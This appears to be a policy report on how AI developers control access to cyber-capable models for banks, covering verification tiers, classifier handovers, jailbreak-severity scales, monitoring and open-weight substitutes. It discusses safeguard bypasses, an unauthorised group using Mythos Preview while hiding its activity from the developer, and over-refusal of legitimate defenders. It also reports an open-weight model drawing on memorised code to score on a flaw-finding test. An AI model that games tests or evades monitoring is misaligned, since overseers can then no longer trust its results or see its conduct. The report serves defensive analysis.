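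| Target review time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team | None in the onboarding guide |
| Work for outside customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed, except through a partner programme |

Customers who buy through a cloud company still face these checks. Those who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud need Anthropic's approval for the programme, and those who use Daybreak through Amazon's need OpenAI's approval.

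A bank can plan around Anthropic's rules more easily because it can see in advance what evidence it needs and roughly how long a decision will take. OpenAI keeps more discretion, which may help it reject a suspicious applicant who meets every formal condition, but also makes a refusal harder to understand or correct.

### Placing a bank's staff

A hypothetical bank has 20,000 employees, 300 of whom work in security. Most of the 300 look for intruders and deal with flaws. Eight carry out practice attacks on ordinary systems, and four test the systems the bank uses to exchange payments with other banks.

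| Group | Staff | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 288 | Defense Access | Blue |
| In-house testers | 8 | Red Team Access | Red |
| Interbank transfer testers | 4 | Red Team Access at first, then Specialized Access if needed | Red, and GPT-6 Cyber if approved |
| Everyone else | 19,700 | No grant | No grant |

The 19,700 employees without a grant can still use the public models, including to review code and fix known flaws. Giving them more access would add thousands of accounts that a thief could steal, with little benefit to the bank.

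The bank's administrator submits one application to Anthropic for the whole organisation. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, its analysts can start while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. The four interbank testers should begin with Red Team Access and record which authorised tasks the model refuses, because they will need that evidence to apply for Specialized Access. Running an important payment system isn't enough on its own to qualify a bank.

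The testers also have to know which systems the bank can authorise them to attack. It can approve an attack on its own connection to a payment network, but it needs the owner's agreement for an attack on machines that belong to the network's operator or another bank.

After a large organisation is approved, an administrator still has to assign each tier to a workspace in Anthropic's API console and add the right people. The workspace can be new or existing, but not the default one. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the user limit for the higher tiers, so a big bank could exceed it by accident. With four testers and 22 other administrators, the bank would have 26 users in a tier that allows 25. According to Anthropic, every workspace then loses its special access until the organisation is back within the limit. Adding one administrator too many could therefore cut off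 the 288 analysts' special access during an attack.

OpenAI also leaves access to Daybreak off by default. A workspace owner enables it for particular staff, who then have to turn Daybreak on in the coding application before making a request. This makes staff less likely to use the less restricted version by accident, but it does nothing to stop a dishonest employee.

A bank that hires outside testers shouldn't lend them its account. The testing firm needs its own approval from Anthropic and permission to serve customers. Its staff can then use the model and give the bank a report they have reviewed.

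### What a verified identity proves

Banks have long known that proof of a customer's identity is poor evidence of honesty. Know-your-customer rules therefore require them not only to identify customers but also to find out who really owns a company that opens an account, understand what the account is for, and watch for payments that don't fit that purpose.

Verification still gives investigators a name to start from. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because the banned user needs another person's documents and not just a new email address. Some criminals will stay away if they have to show their face.

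Verification proves only that a real person or company passed the check on a particular day. It doesn't show what they intend to do, whether they will change their mind, or who will be using the account next month. Banks already have this problem with money mules, people with genuine documents who let criminals move money through their accounts. An approved security researcher could rent out an account in the same way.

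Judging what customers do after the check is also harder for AI developers than for banks. A bank sees how much money moves and where it goes, and can compare that with the customer's stated business. When a user asks a model to attack a server, the developer usually can't tell who owns the server, and a legitimate test may produce exactly the same requests as a crime.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty by asking for technical proof that a tester controls the system to be tested. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to place a particular code on the site. A tester could do the same before attacking a server that faces the internet. This check would be harder to arrange for a bank's internal systems, and an intruder who already controls a machine could pass it, but it would still be better evidence than a ticked box.

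### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first restricted release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and kept using it regularly. Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

One of them had worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of the company's models and software for that purpose. The group reached Mythos by using this access and information it had pieced together online. According to a longer extract of Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's post of the same title, the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

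Checking identities would not have prevented this, because the contractor was a real person with a real job and a legitimate reason to use Anthropic's models. The last of the five checks failed, because permission to evaluate some models let the contractor, and then the contractor's friends, use a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners.

The group said it only wanted to play with new models. It avoided hacking requests and built simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg saw documents that supported the group's claim that it had access, but the account of its harmless motive came from the person whose access it used, who had an obvious reason to make the episode sound innocent.

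Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating. It had found no sign of a breach outside the contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own network but doesn't show what the group did with the model. Anthropic does not appear to have published final findings.

No bank is known to have suffered from the incident, but it was embarrassing. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) notes that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The incident also showed that a developer has to control access by its suppliers' staff as carefully as access by its customers' staff.

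Limiting the number of users reduces the chance that someone misuses or shares access. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 2.5% with 25 users, 7.2% with 75, and 95% with 3,000, which is the total if 50 organisations each give access to 60 people. The true rate is unknown, and background checks may lower it, but even very trustworthy people become a risk in large numbers.

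A bank might notice a dishonest insider if that person uses the model for work outside their job or runs a test that nobody approved. The bank can check for either sign only if it keeps a list of approved tests and compares the model's logs with that list.

### Stolen accounts, resellers and front companies

Someone who steals an account also gains the trust its owner has built up. CyberCartel, the group that targeted financial organisations in Latin America, gained access to Claude through a compromised credential, so better identity checks on new customers would probably not have stopped it. A login from an unfamiliar place or a sudden switch from office work to hacking may reveal that an account has been stolen.

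Phishing-resistant sign-in makes credentials harder to steal, and short expiry times limit how long stolen ones work. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses also stops a stolen GPT-6 Cyber key from working on the thief's own computer. The key would still work for an intruder who can send requests through the bank's network.

When a company resells access to a model, the developer may have checked only that company, not its customers. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches probably reached DeepSeek's model through such a reseller. Signs that an account is secretly reselling access include work on many unrelated organisations' systems, or far more traffic than its approved team could produce.

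Both American developers forbid their trusted customers from passing on access without permission. Anthropic approves two kinds of outside service. In one, a security firm's staff use Claude and give the customer a finished report. In the other, which so far covers only defensive work, customers use a product but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model.

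OpenAI's partner programme lets companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The programme could help small banks that would struggle to meet the conditions for direct access. It also makes OpenAI rely more on its partners to notice malicious customers.

Front companies, which hide who is really behind them, are a greater worry with state-backed teams than with ordinary criminals. Requiring a company to have been registered for at least a year will stop someone who founded one last week, but a patient team can wait or buy an older firm. The required tester certifications and evidence of client work are harder to fake, although real professionals may work for a front without knowing it. Anthropic's list of required evidence doesn't mention a company's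 ultimate owners, whom a bank would normally have to identify. Clients that nobody can reach, or staff whose careers can't be traced outside the company's own website, should prompt a closer look.

An attacker could also get hired by an approved company. North Korean groups already use false identities to apply for jobs at financial firms, so employers' background checks matter to AI developers as well.

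Foreign access is a particular concern for the US government. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says that fears of unauthorised Chinese use reportedly contributed to the June export controls. At the time, Anthropic could not identify which of its users were foreign nationals. The new checks may not fully solve that problem, because Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but the organisation decides which of its staff to add. If the government issued a similar order today, Anthropic would know which banks had special access, but perhaps not the nationality of every tester.

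### Defenders refused by mistake

Stricter checks also shut out honest people. In August, an OpenAI forum user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had used Blue for more than a month, lost access through a technical fault, and then failed the new check. OpenAI has since admitted that some individual users lost access to Blue because of its own error. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

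Other complaints are harder to assess. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user said Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately, while OpenAI's had refused them even though they passed the identity check. Alenezi said in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that his check kept failing, and described himself as a certified researcher who looks for security flaws with companies' permission. People whose applications go smoothly rarely post about them, so these cases don't show how common wrongful refusals are. OpenAI may also have had good reasons it didn't disclose.

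Most banks apply as organisations, through a different process, so these faults wouldn't necessarily affect them. But banks also depend on independent researchers who report flaws and on volunteers who maintain open-source software. If a check blocks those people, banks may never learn about the flaws they would have found.

Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply for access. One check stops 90 of the attackers and refuses 5% of the defenders, or 495 people. A stricter check stops 95 attackers but refuses 15% of the defenders, or 1,485 people. To stop five more attackers, the stricter check refuses 990 more defenders.

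That could be a reasonable trade-off for a tier like Red, where one bad user can do a lot of damage and honest testers usually have an employer to vouch for them. It is much harder to justify for everyday defensive work, especially if attackers who are refused access can use another model.

A good appeals process could admit many of the honest applicants who were refused, while letting in far fewer attackers. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain which check caused it. Keeping the details secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but it also leaves genuine researchers with no idea what to fix. A human reviewer who could re-examine the evidence would help.

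## Watching for misuse and stopping it

An identity check can't show what someone will do with a model, so developers also watch how people use their models. Suppose a criminal has stolen a bank employee's account and asks Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, to help break into a payment system. The model's training should make it decline. If it doesn't, a safeguard classifier should block the reply. Other software may then compare the request with earlier ones and alert an investigator, who can close the account and warn the authorities.

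| Layer | What it relies on | What a mistake costs an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation | An unanswered question |
| Safeguard classifier | Each request and answer | An answer from a weaker model, or none |
| Review of patterns | Days or weeks of activity, sometimes across accounts | A stranger may read confidential work |
| Suspension | An investigator's findings | The loss of the model, perhaps during an attack |
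| Notice to the authorities | The same findings, and evidence of who was responsible | A police inquiry |

The later layers need better evidence because their mistakes do more harm.

### Refusals and handovers

The early layers are much stronger in some models than in others. The non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable ways past the safeguards of the two weakest, but none past those of the two strongest (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026). A model could do well on such a test by refusing everything, which would make it useless to a bank. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

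When Fable 5's classifiers handed a hacking request to the weaker Opus 4.8, the user got a notice. Anthropic considers handing over a request much better for users than refusing it, but an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find in June, so a handover mainly withholds the newer model's extra ability.

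Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with the handover switched off, so the classifiers simply blocked replies. The model made no progress on the hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner did try, using 30 publicly known methods, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. Those were single requests, though, and a real attack takes many steps, some of which look harmless on their own.

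Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first silently lowered the quality of answers for people who wanted help training frontier models. After an outcry, it switched to telling users when it handed over their requests. Attackers can use these notices to learn which requests to reword. But a bank that unknowingly gets a worse answer may think its software is safe when it isn't, so open handovers seem the better choice for security work.

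### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four classes. The table gives examples that matter to banks.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing payment rails or interbank messaging for weaknesses | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
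| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Installing patches, reading logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The classifiers can't sort every request correctly. If they blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous, some dangerous ones would look mild enough to get through. Anthropic therefore set them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. These blocked requests are the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

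The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifiers. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow kind of request, and when the margin is wide, Anthropic may well have blocked that kind only as a precaution. Anthropic says the Amazon case was a bypass of this sort. The classifier it added afterwards blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic can narrow a classifier's safety margin again once it knows more. In August, for example, it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it.

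The hacking classifiers cover phishing emails that deliver malware, but not ordinary fraud and scams, which also concern banks. Anthropic treats those separately, and it has other classifiers for some of the topics the hacking classifiers leave out. Fable 5's strong results on hacking are therefore not evidence that the model would refuse to help a scammer.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good filter mostly flags innocent people if attackers are rare. If a model handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 50,000 innocent ones.

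- malicious sessions flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- harmless sessions flagged: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995
- total: 50,090, of which one in 527 is malicious

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 5% is close to the upper limit Anthropic gave for the share of Fable 5 sessions in which a classifier triggered, but that limit covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. Nobody outside the company knows how many sessions are malicious. Even if there were ten times as many as assumed here, only one flagged session in 54 would be malicious.

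The same numbers can be used to estimate how much harmless work a safety margin interrupts. Suppose a narrower margin would have wrongly triggered on only 1% of harmless sessions but caught only 80 of the malicious ones. The wider margin stops 15 more malicious sessions but interrupts about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,700 for each extra malicious session stopped. If each interruption wastes two minutes, stopping one more malicious session takes up about 90 hours of other people's time. That is little time if the session would have led to a break-in at a bank, but a lot if the attacker simply gets the same help elsewhere.

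A developer can't ban 50,000 people to stop 95, though it can accept that many false alarms when each leads only to a handover. It also can't easily have someone read every flagged session, because at five minutes each, that would take one person more than 500 working days.

Counting alarms over an account's history helps developers tell attackers from innocent users. Over 20 sessions, an innocent user would set off about one alarm on average, while an attacker would set off 19. Even an attacker who got past the filter half the time would set off ten. But a bank's security analyst, whose normal work looks like hacking, could set off an alarm every day. An attacker could also spread 20 sessions over 20 accounts, so that each account set off about one alarm, like an innocent user's. Developers therefore need to know what a user's job is and look for links between accounts.

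Suppose a check of account history keeps 80% of the flagged malicious sessions and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. That leaves 76 malicious sessions and 500 harmless ones, so about one in eight is malicious. At half an hour each, a person could review them all in 288 hours. Banning everyone on the list automatically would still punish more than six innocent users for each attacker, so a human has to make the final decision. The extra check also drops 19 malicious sessions that the filter had caught.

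### How serious is a bypass?

After the export controls of June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | The bypass works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
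| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In July Anthropic published a draft scale that adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. A bypass that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets a 0, however easy it is to find and use.

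Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw just before that would have been serious. The same bypass would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

It makes sense to judge a bypass by what it lets attackers do that existing tools don't, but this could leave every company's safeguards weak. If five companies' models can all be tricked into writing the same exploit, each company can truthfully say that its own bypass gives attackers nothing new. No company then has an urgent reason to fix its bypass, even though fixing all five would hinder attackers. The companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to fix shared weaknesses together.

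Scores on the scale also depend on who assigns them, and developers have a reason to give low scores to bypasses of their own models. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of what outside researchers report, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee action. Outside scoring would help with the disputes over severity, but researchers would still need agreed deadlines for repairs.

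Work on the idea has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November it published version 1.0 of a rating framework with very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. So almost six months after the export controls, developers and governments still have no settled standard.

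Anthropic has said that if someone were using a bypass to cause devastating harm, for example to a banking system, it would begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was setting up a team to watch for urgent reports around the clock.

### Keeping records of confidential work

A developer has to store requests to compare them over time. Many banks had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer discards each request and answer after processing it. In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), this overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers who wanted the models could not opt out.

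Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. A stolen account may also look normal until someone compares this week's use with last week's.

Banks have good reasons to object to AI companies keeping records of their use. They may have to tell customers which companies hold their data, and strict rules can limit who may see some of it. The records could also be valuable to an attacker. If a bank uses a model to look for flaws in its own systems, the stored answers may list flaws it hasn't fixed.

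Anthropic tried to limit these risks. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and they can't alter the log that records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. These measures make abuse by Anthropic's staff less likely, but they don't help a bank whose rules forbid outsiders to see the data.

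Both developers have since designed ways to monitor use without reading customers' work. OpenAI previewed its Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 customers and worked with a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large American banks.

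| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its most capable models | With Anthropic or a cloud company | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
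| OpenAI's Private Retention | On OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under Private Safety Processing, the company learns only the type and severity of a problem. It can act on that information, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

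Anthropic's version sends its alerts to the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen an honest bank's account, because the bank knows better than Anthropic what work its staff should be doing, but a front company would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and can act against an account, but that risk gives it good reason to check carefully who qualifies.

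The bank also has to review the alerts, a job that now falls to the customer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If a large bank had 100,000 sessions a week and the software flagged one in 1,000, its staff would have 100 alerts to review. At half an hour each, that is more than one full-time job. KB Kookmin, which had only 17 dedicated security specialists, might struggle to spare someone to review them.

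In late November, 30-day data retention was still the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work until the new system was ready, and Anthropic could withdraw this exception. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change, which Willing describes as a retreat after pressure from business customers.

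By early December, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available. Banks that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock have to wait for it before they can join Anthropic's programme for verified security users. Outside Bedrock, the programme normally requires Anthropic to keep data, but organisations with an exemption can use it with zero retention for internal work. Some of the users with the fewest restrictions may therefore also leave the fewest records with Anthropic. A bank that uses the programme with zero retention should keep its own logs and have someone outside the testing team read them.

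### What the developers have caught

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse, about 16 a week, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they coordinate the work rather than in their technical skill. A filter for expert questions would therefore miss some of the most dangerous users, who may ask simple questions but have AI agents carry out many stages of an attack.

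The number of bans doesn't measure how much misuse Anthropic missed. If bans doubled next year, the cause could be twice as many attackers, better detection, or attackers opening more accounts each. The number also doesn't show how long the accounts were active before Anthropic closed them, which affects how many victims there are. The Seoul group described earlier broke into about 37 organisations a month once it used AI. An attacker working at that pace would have about nine victims if the developer took a week to ban it, and about one if the developer took a day.

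Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a second set of cases, all operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons work. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or the Mythos models.

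That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work than it might seem. Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days in the period. Some attackers may have used it without Anthropic noticing, and others may have found that cheaper models were good enough.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as ways it learns of misuse. Outsiders played a large part in uncovering several of the best-known cases of 2026. Amazon's researchers found the June bypass, Straiker exposed CyberCartel, and CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's files. Bloomberg revealed the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview after two weeks.

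These cases show that a developer shouldn't rely only on its own monitoring. It also needs a way for banks and researchers to report suspicious accounts, and staff to respond to those reports, including at night. The cases don't show that outsiders catch more misuse than developers do, because security companies and journalists have a strong incentive to publicise what they find, while a developer may close an account without telling anyone.

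### Telling the victims

A developer that catches an attacker may know which banks the attacker was targeting before those banks do. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In June it also promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse. That promise doesn't cover notifying victims, so a targeted bank may learn of the attack only from an official, and a foreign bank may wait longer.

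Developers already exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum told American lawmakers in June that it had set up a way for its members to share information about threats. This could stop attackers from moving to another company after one bans them. But none of the forum's six members is a bank. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling on governments to share intelligence and help pay for cyber defence. The letter proposed no specific sums, according to the Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).

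A developer could give a bank a useful warning while sharing very little confidential information. It could tell the bank when the activity took place, what kind of attack it was, which of the bank's systems the attacker named and which internet addresses were involved. The bank could then check its logs for those addresses without seeing any prompts. A bank that had found an intruder could likewise send the developer the times and addresses, and the developer could look for accounts active at those times.

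The law limits even this much sharing. Privacy rules in Europe can treat an internet address as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for passing it on. An American bank that reports suspicious activity to the government generally can't tell outsiders that it has done so. The US rules that protect banks when they exchange information about suspected money laundering were written for financial institutions, not AI developers. Contracts with customers may restrict developers further. None of this rules out sharing, but lawyers should agree on the terms before an attack, because a bank may have only hours to respond.

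The new privacy arrangements make it harder to warn victims. If someone steals one company's account and uses it to attack a bank, OpenAI may learn only that the account shows signs of serious hacking. It could suspend the account, but it wouldn't know which bank to warn. Only the company whose account was stolen could identify the bank, and it may be reluctant to admit what happened. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring customers who keep their own records to warn any victims they identify.

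A developer may have deleted its records by the time a bank asks for help. KB Kookmin took almost 68 hours to notice its break-in, which is slow but well within the 30 days that Anthropic keeps records. If a bank discovered an intruder after two months, the developer would usually have deleted them.

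## Working out how much protection is left when attackers can use other models

A criminal whose account Anthropic closes can sign up with another company or download an open-weight model. The ban still helps to the extent that the substitute model is worse.

### What a refusal takes away

Suppose attackers succeed in 5% of their attempts with ordinary tools, 30% with the best substitute and 45% with a restricted model. The restricted model's uplift, U, is then 40 percentage points, and the substitute's uplift, V, is 25. Identity checks, classifiers and bans together keep a share b of attackers away from the restricted model. Each of those attackers loses U but gets V by switching, so the controls reduce the average uplift by

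b × (U − V)

If the controls stop 90% of attackers, they remove 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points of uplift, about a third of the original 40. A developer that forgot about substitutes would calculate 0.9 × 40 = 36 points instead. The remaining uplift is 26.5 points, of which 22.5 come from attackers who switched to another model and 4 from the 10% who still got the restricted one.

Once substitutes are this good, stricter checks add little. Stopping 99% of attackers would remove another 1.35 points. A better substitute that raised V from 25 to 35 would far outweigh that gain, because the controls would then remove only 4.5 points.

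An attacker's best substitute is the most capable model they can get that will do the work. This may be an open-weight model or a hosted model with weak safeguards. Attackers can also combine models from several companies, as the attacker behind the Korean bank breaches did.

Some people who meet a refusal give up on AI altogether. If only a share s of them switch, the controls remove

b × (U − sV)

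With the same numbers and half of the blocked attackers switching, that comes to 24.75 points.

### Who gives up and who switches

The next table applies this formula to attempts on a moderately protected company network. All the inputs are assumptions, and the results are rounded.

| Skill tier | U | V | Stopped (b) | Of those, switch (s) | Points removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
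| Novices | 40 | 25 | 95% | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Technically trained non-specialists | 40 | 25 | 90% | 90% | 16 | 24 |
| Organised criminal groups | 30 | 20 | 60% | 100% | 6 | 24 |
| State-backed teams | 10 | 7 | 30% | 100% | 1 | 9 |

Novices gain a lot from either model because using an agent takes little skill. Few of them could pass a business check or would know where to buy a stolen account, so access controls keep nearly all of them from using the restricted model. Some then lose interest, but others can switch to an open-weight model without running it at home, since many companies host such models and ask for little more than a payment card. If those companies start checking their customers, fewer novices will switch. Where an ordinary public model is enough, as it was in RAND's retest, novices don't need the restricted one.

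Most people in the second tier would switch to an open-weight model, because a programmer or network administrator can rent a machine and install one. A few would get through the checks instead, because they have real jobs and could describe plausible security work.

Criminal groups can buy access or steal it, as CyberCartel did in Latin America, and they have no reason to give up after a refusal. Their uplift is smaller because they can already break into many networks by themselves. They gain mostly scale, and the same formula applies to that. Suppose a group breaks into 3 companies a month with ordinary tools, 24 with a substitute and 30 with the restricted model. If the controls keep 60% of such groups from using the restricted model and those groups use the substitute instead, the controls prevent an average of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 break-ins per group each month and leave 26.4.

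State-backed teams can set up front companies, and some can turn to developers in their own country. They might even steal a restricted model's weights, after which none of its developer's controls would apply.

Access controls stop fewer break-ins by criminal groups than by novices, but they can still prevent more damage by criminal groups because each of those break-ins is more costly. If a novice's break-in costs the victim $200,000 and a criminal group's costs $10 million, then over 100 attempts by each, the controls prevent about $5 million of damage by novices and $60 million by criminal groups.

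### How good the substitutes are

For some tasks V equals U, so access controls don't reduce the threat. After the June export controls, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to find. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found them. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The test covered only a handful of flaws, so its results can't be extended to harder work.

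In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, found a wide gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best models on harder work. They tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model built no complete exploit for any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best models built exploits for 20 on average. It took over The Last Ones, AISI's practice company network, in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

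For a novice who could do nothing alone, those runs imply a U of about 65 points and a V of about 10 on that network. Controls that stop 90% of novices would remove roughly 50 points, even if every novice they stopped switched to Kimi K3.

The gap narrowed about a month later, when the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison of the two models on the same Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. In early June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. One company, Z.ai, came close on this test in less than three months.

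Newer restricted models are further ahead, though mostly at building exploits. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). A criminal who has to use GLM-5.3 instead of Mythos 5 therefore loses little help with finding flaws but much more help with exploiting them.

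Scores on public software may also exaggerate what an open-weight model can do to a bank's own code. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too. Remembering the original code doesn't help an attacker with software that a bank wrote and never published, but banks also use many open-source components.

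A restriction's effect depends heavily on the target. The table assumes that the controls stop 90% of attackers and that all of those attackers switch to other models.

| Hypothetical target | U | V | Points removed | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old server with known flaws | 90 | 88 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Moderately protected network | 60 | 25 | 31.5 | 53% |
| Well-protected network | 15 | 1 | 12.6 | 84% |

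Restricting access to the best models does almost nothing to protect a bank that has neglected basic security, because attackers can break in with weaker ones. It does more for a well-defended bank, because attackers have little chance of breaking in without the best models.

This partly answers *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), which argues that freely available models have closed the gap and that limits on access no longer matter. Uren is right about the old server, but for the other two targets, limits on access matter until V catches up with U. Tests of Kimi K3 a month after his article suggest that it had not.

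### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers often express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched a closed model that was four months old on short tasks and one that was almost seven months old on practice networks.

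*Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months in October. CAISI had estimated about four months for the same model in September. In December Sebastian Raschka, who researches language models, measured general ability and found a lag of about three months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method.

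| Estimate, all 2026 | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

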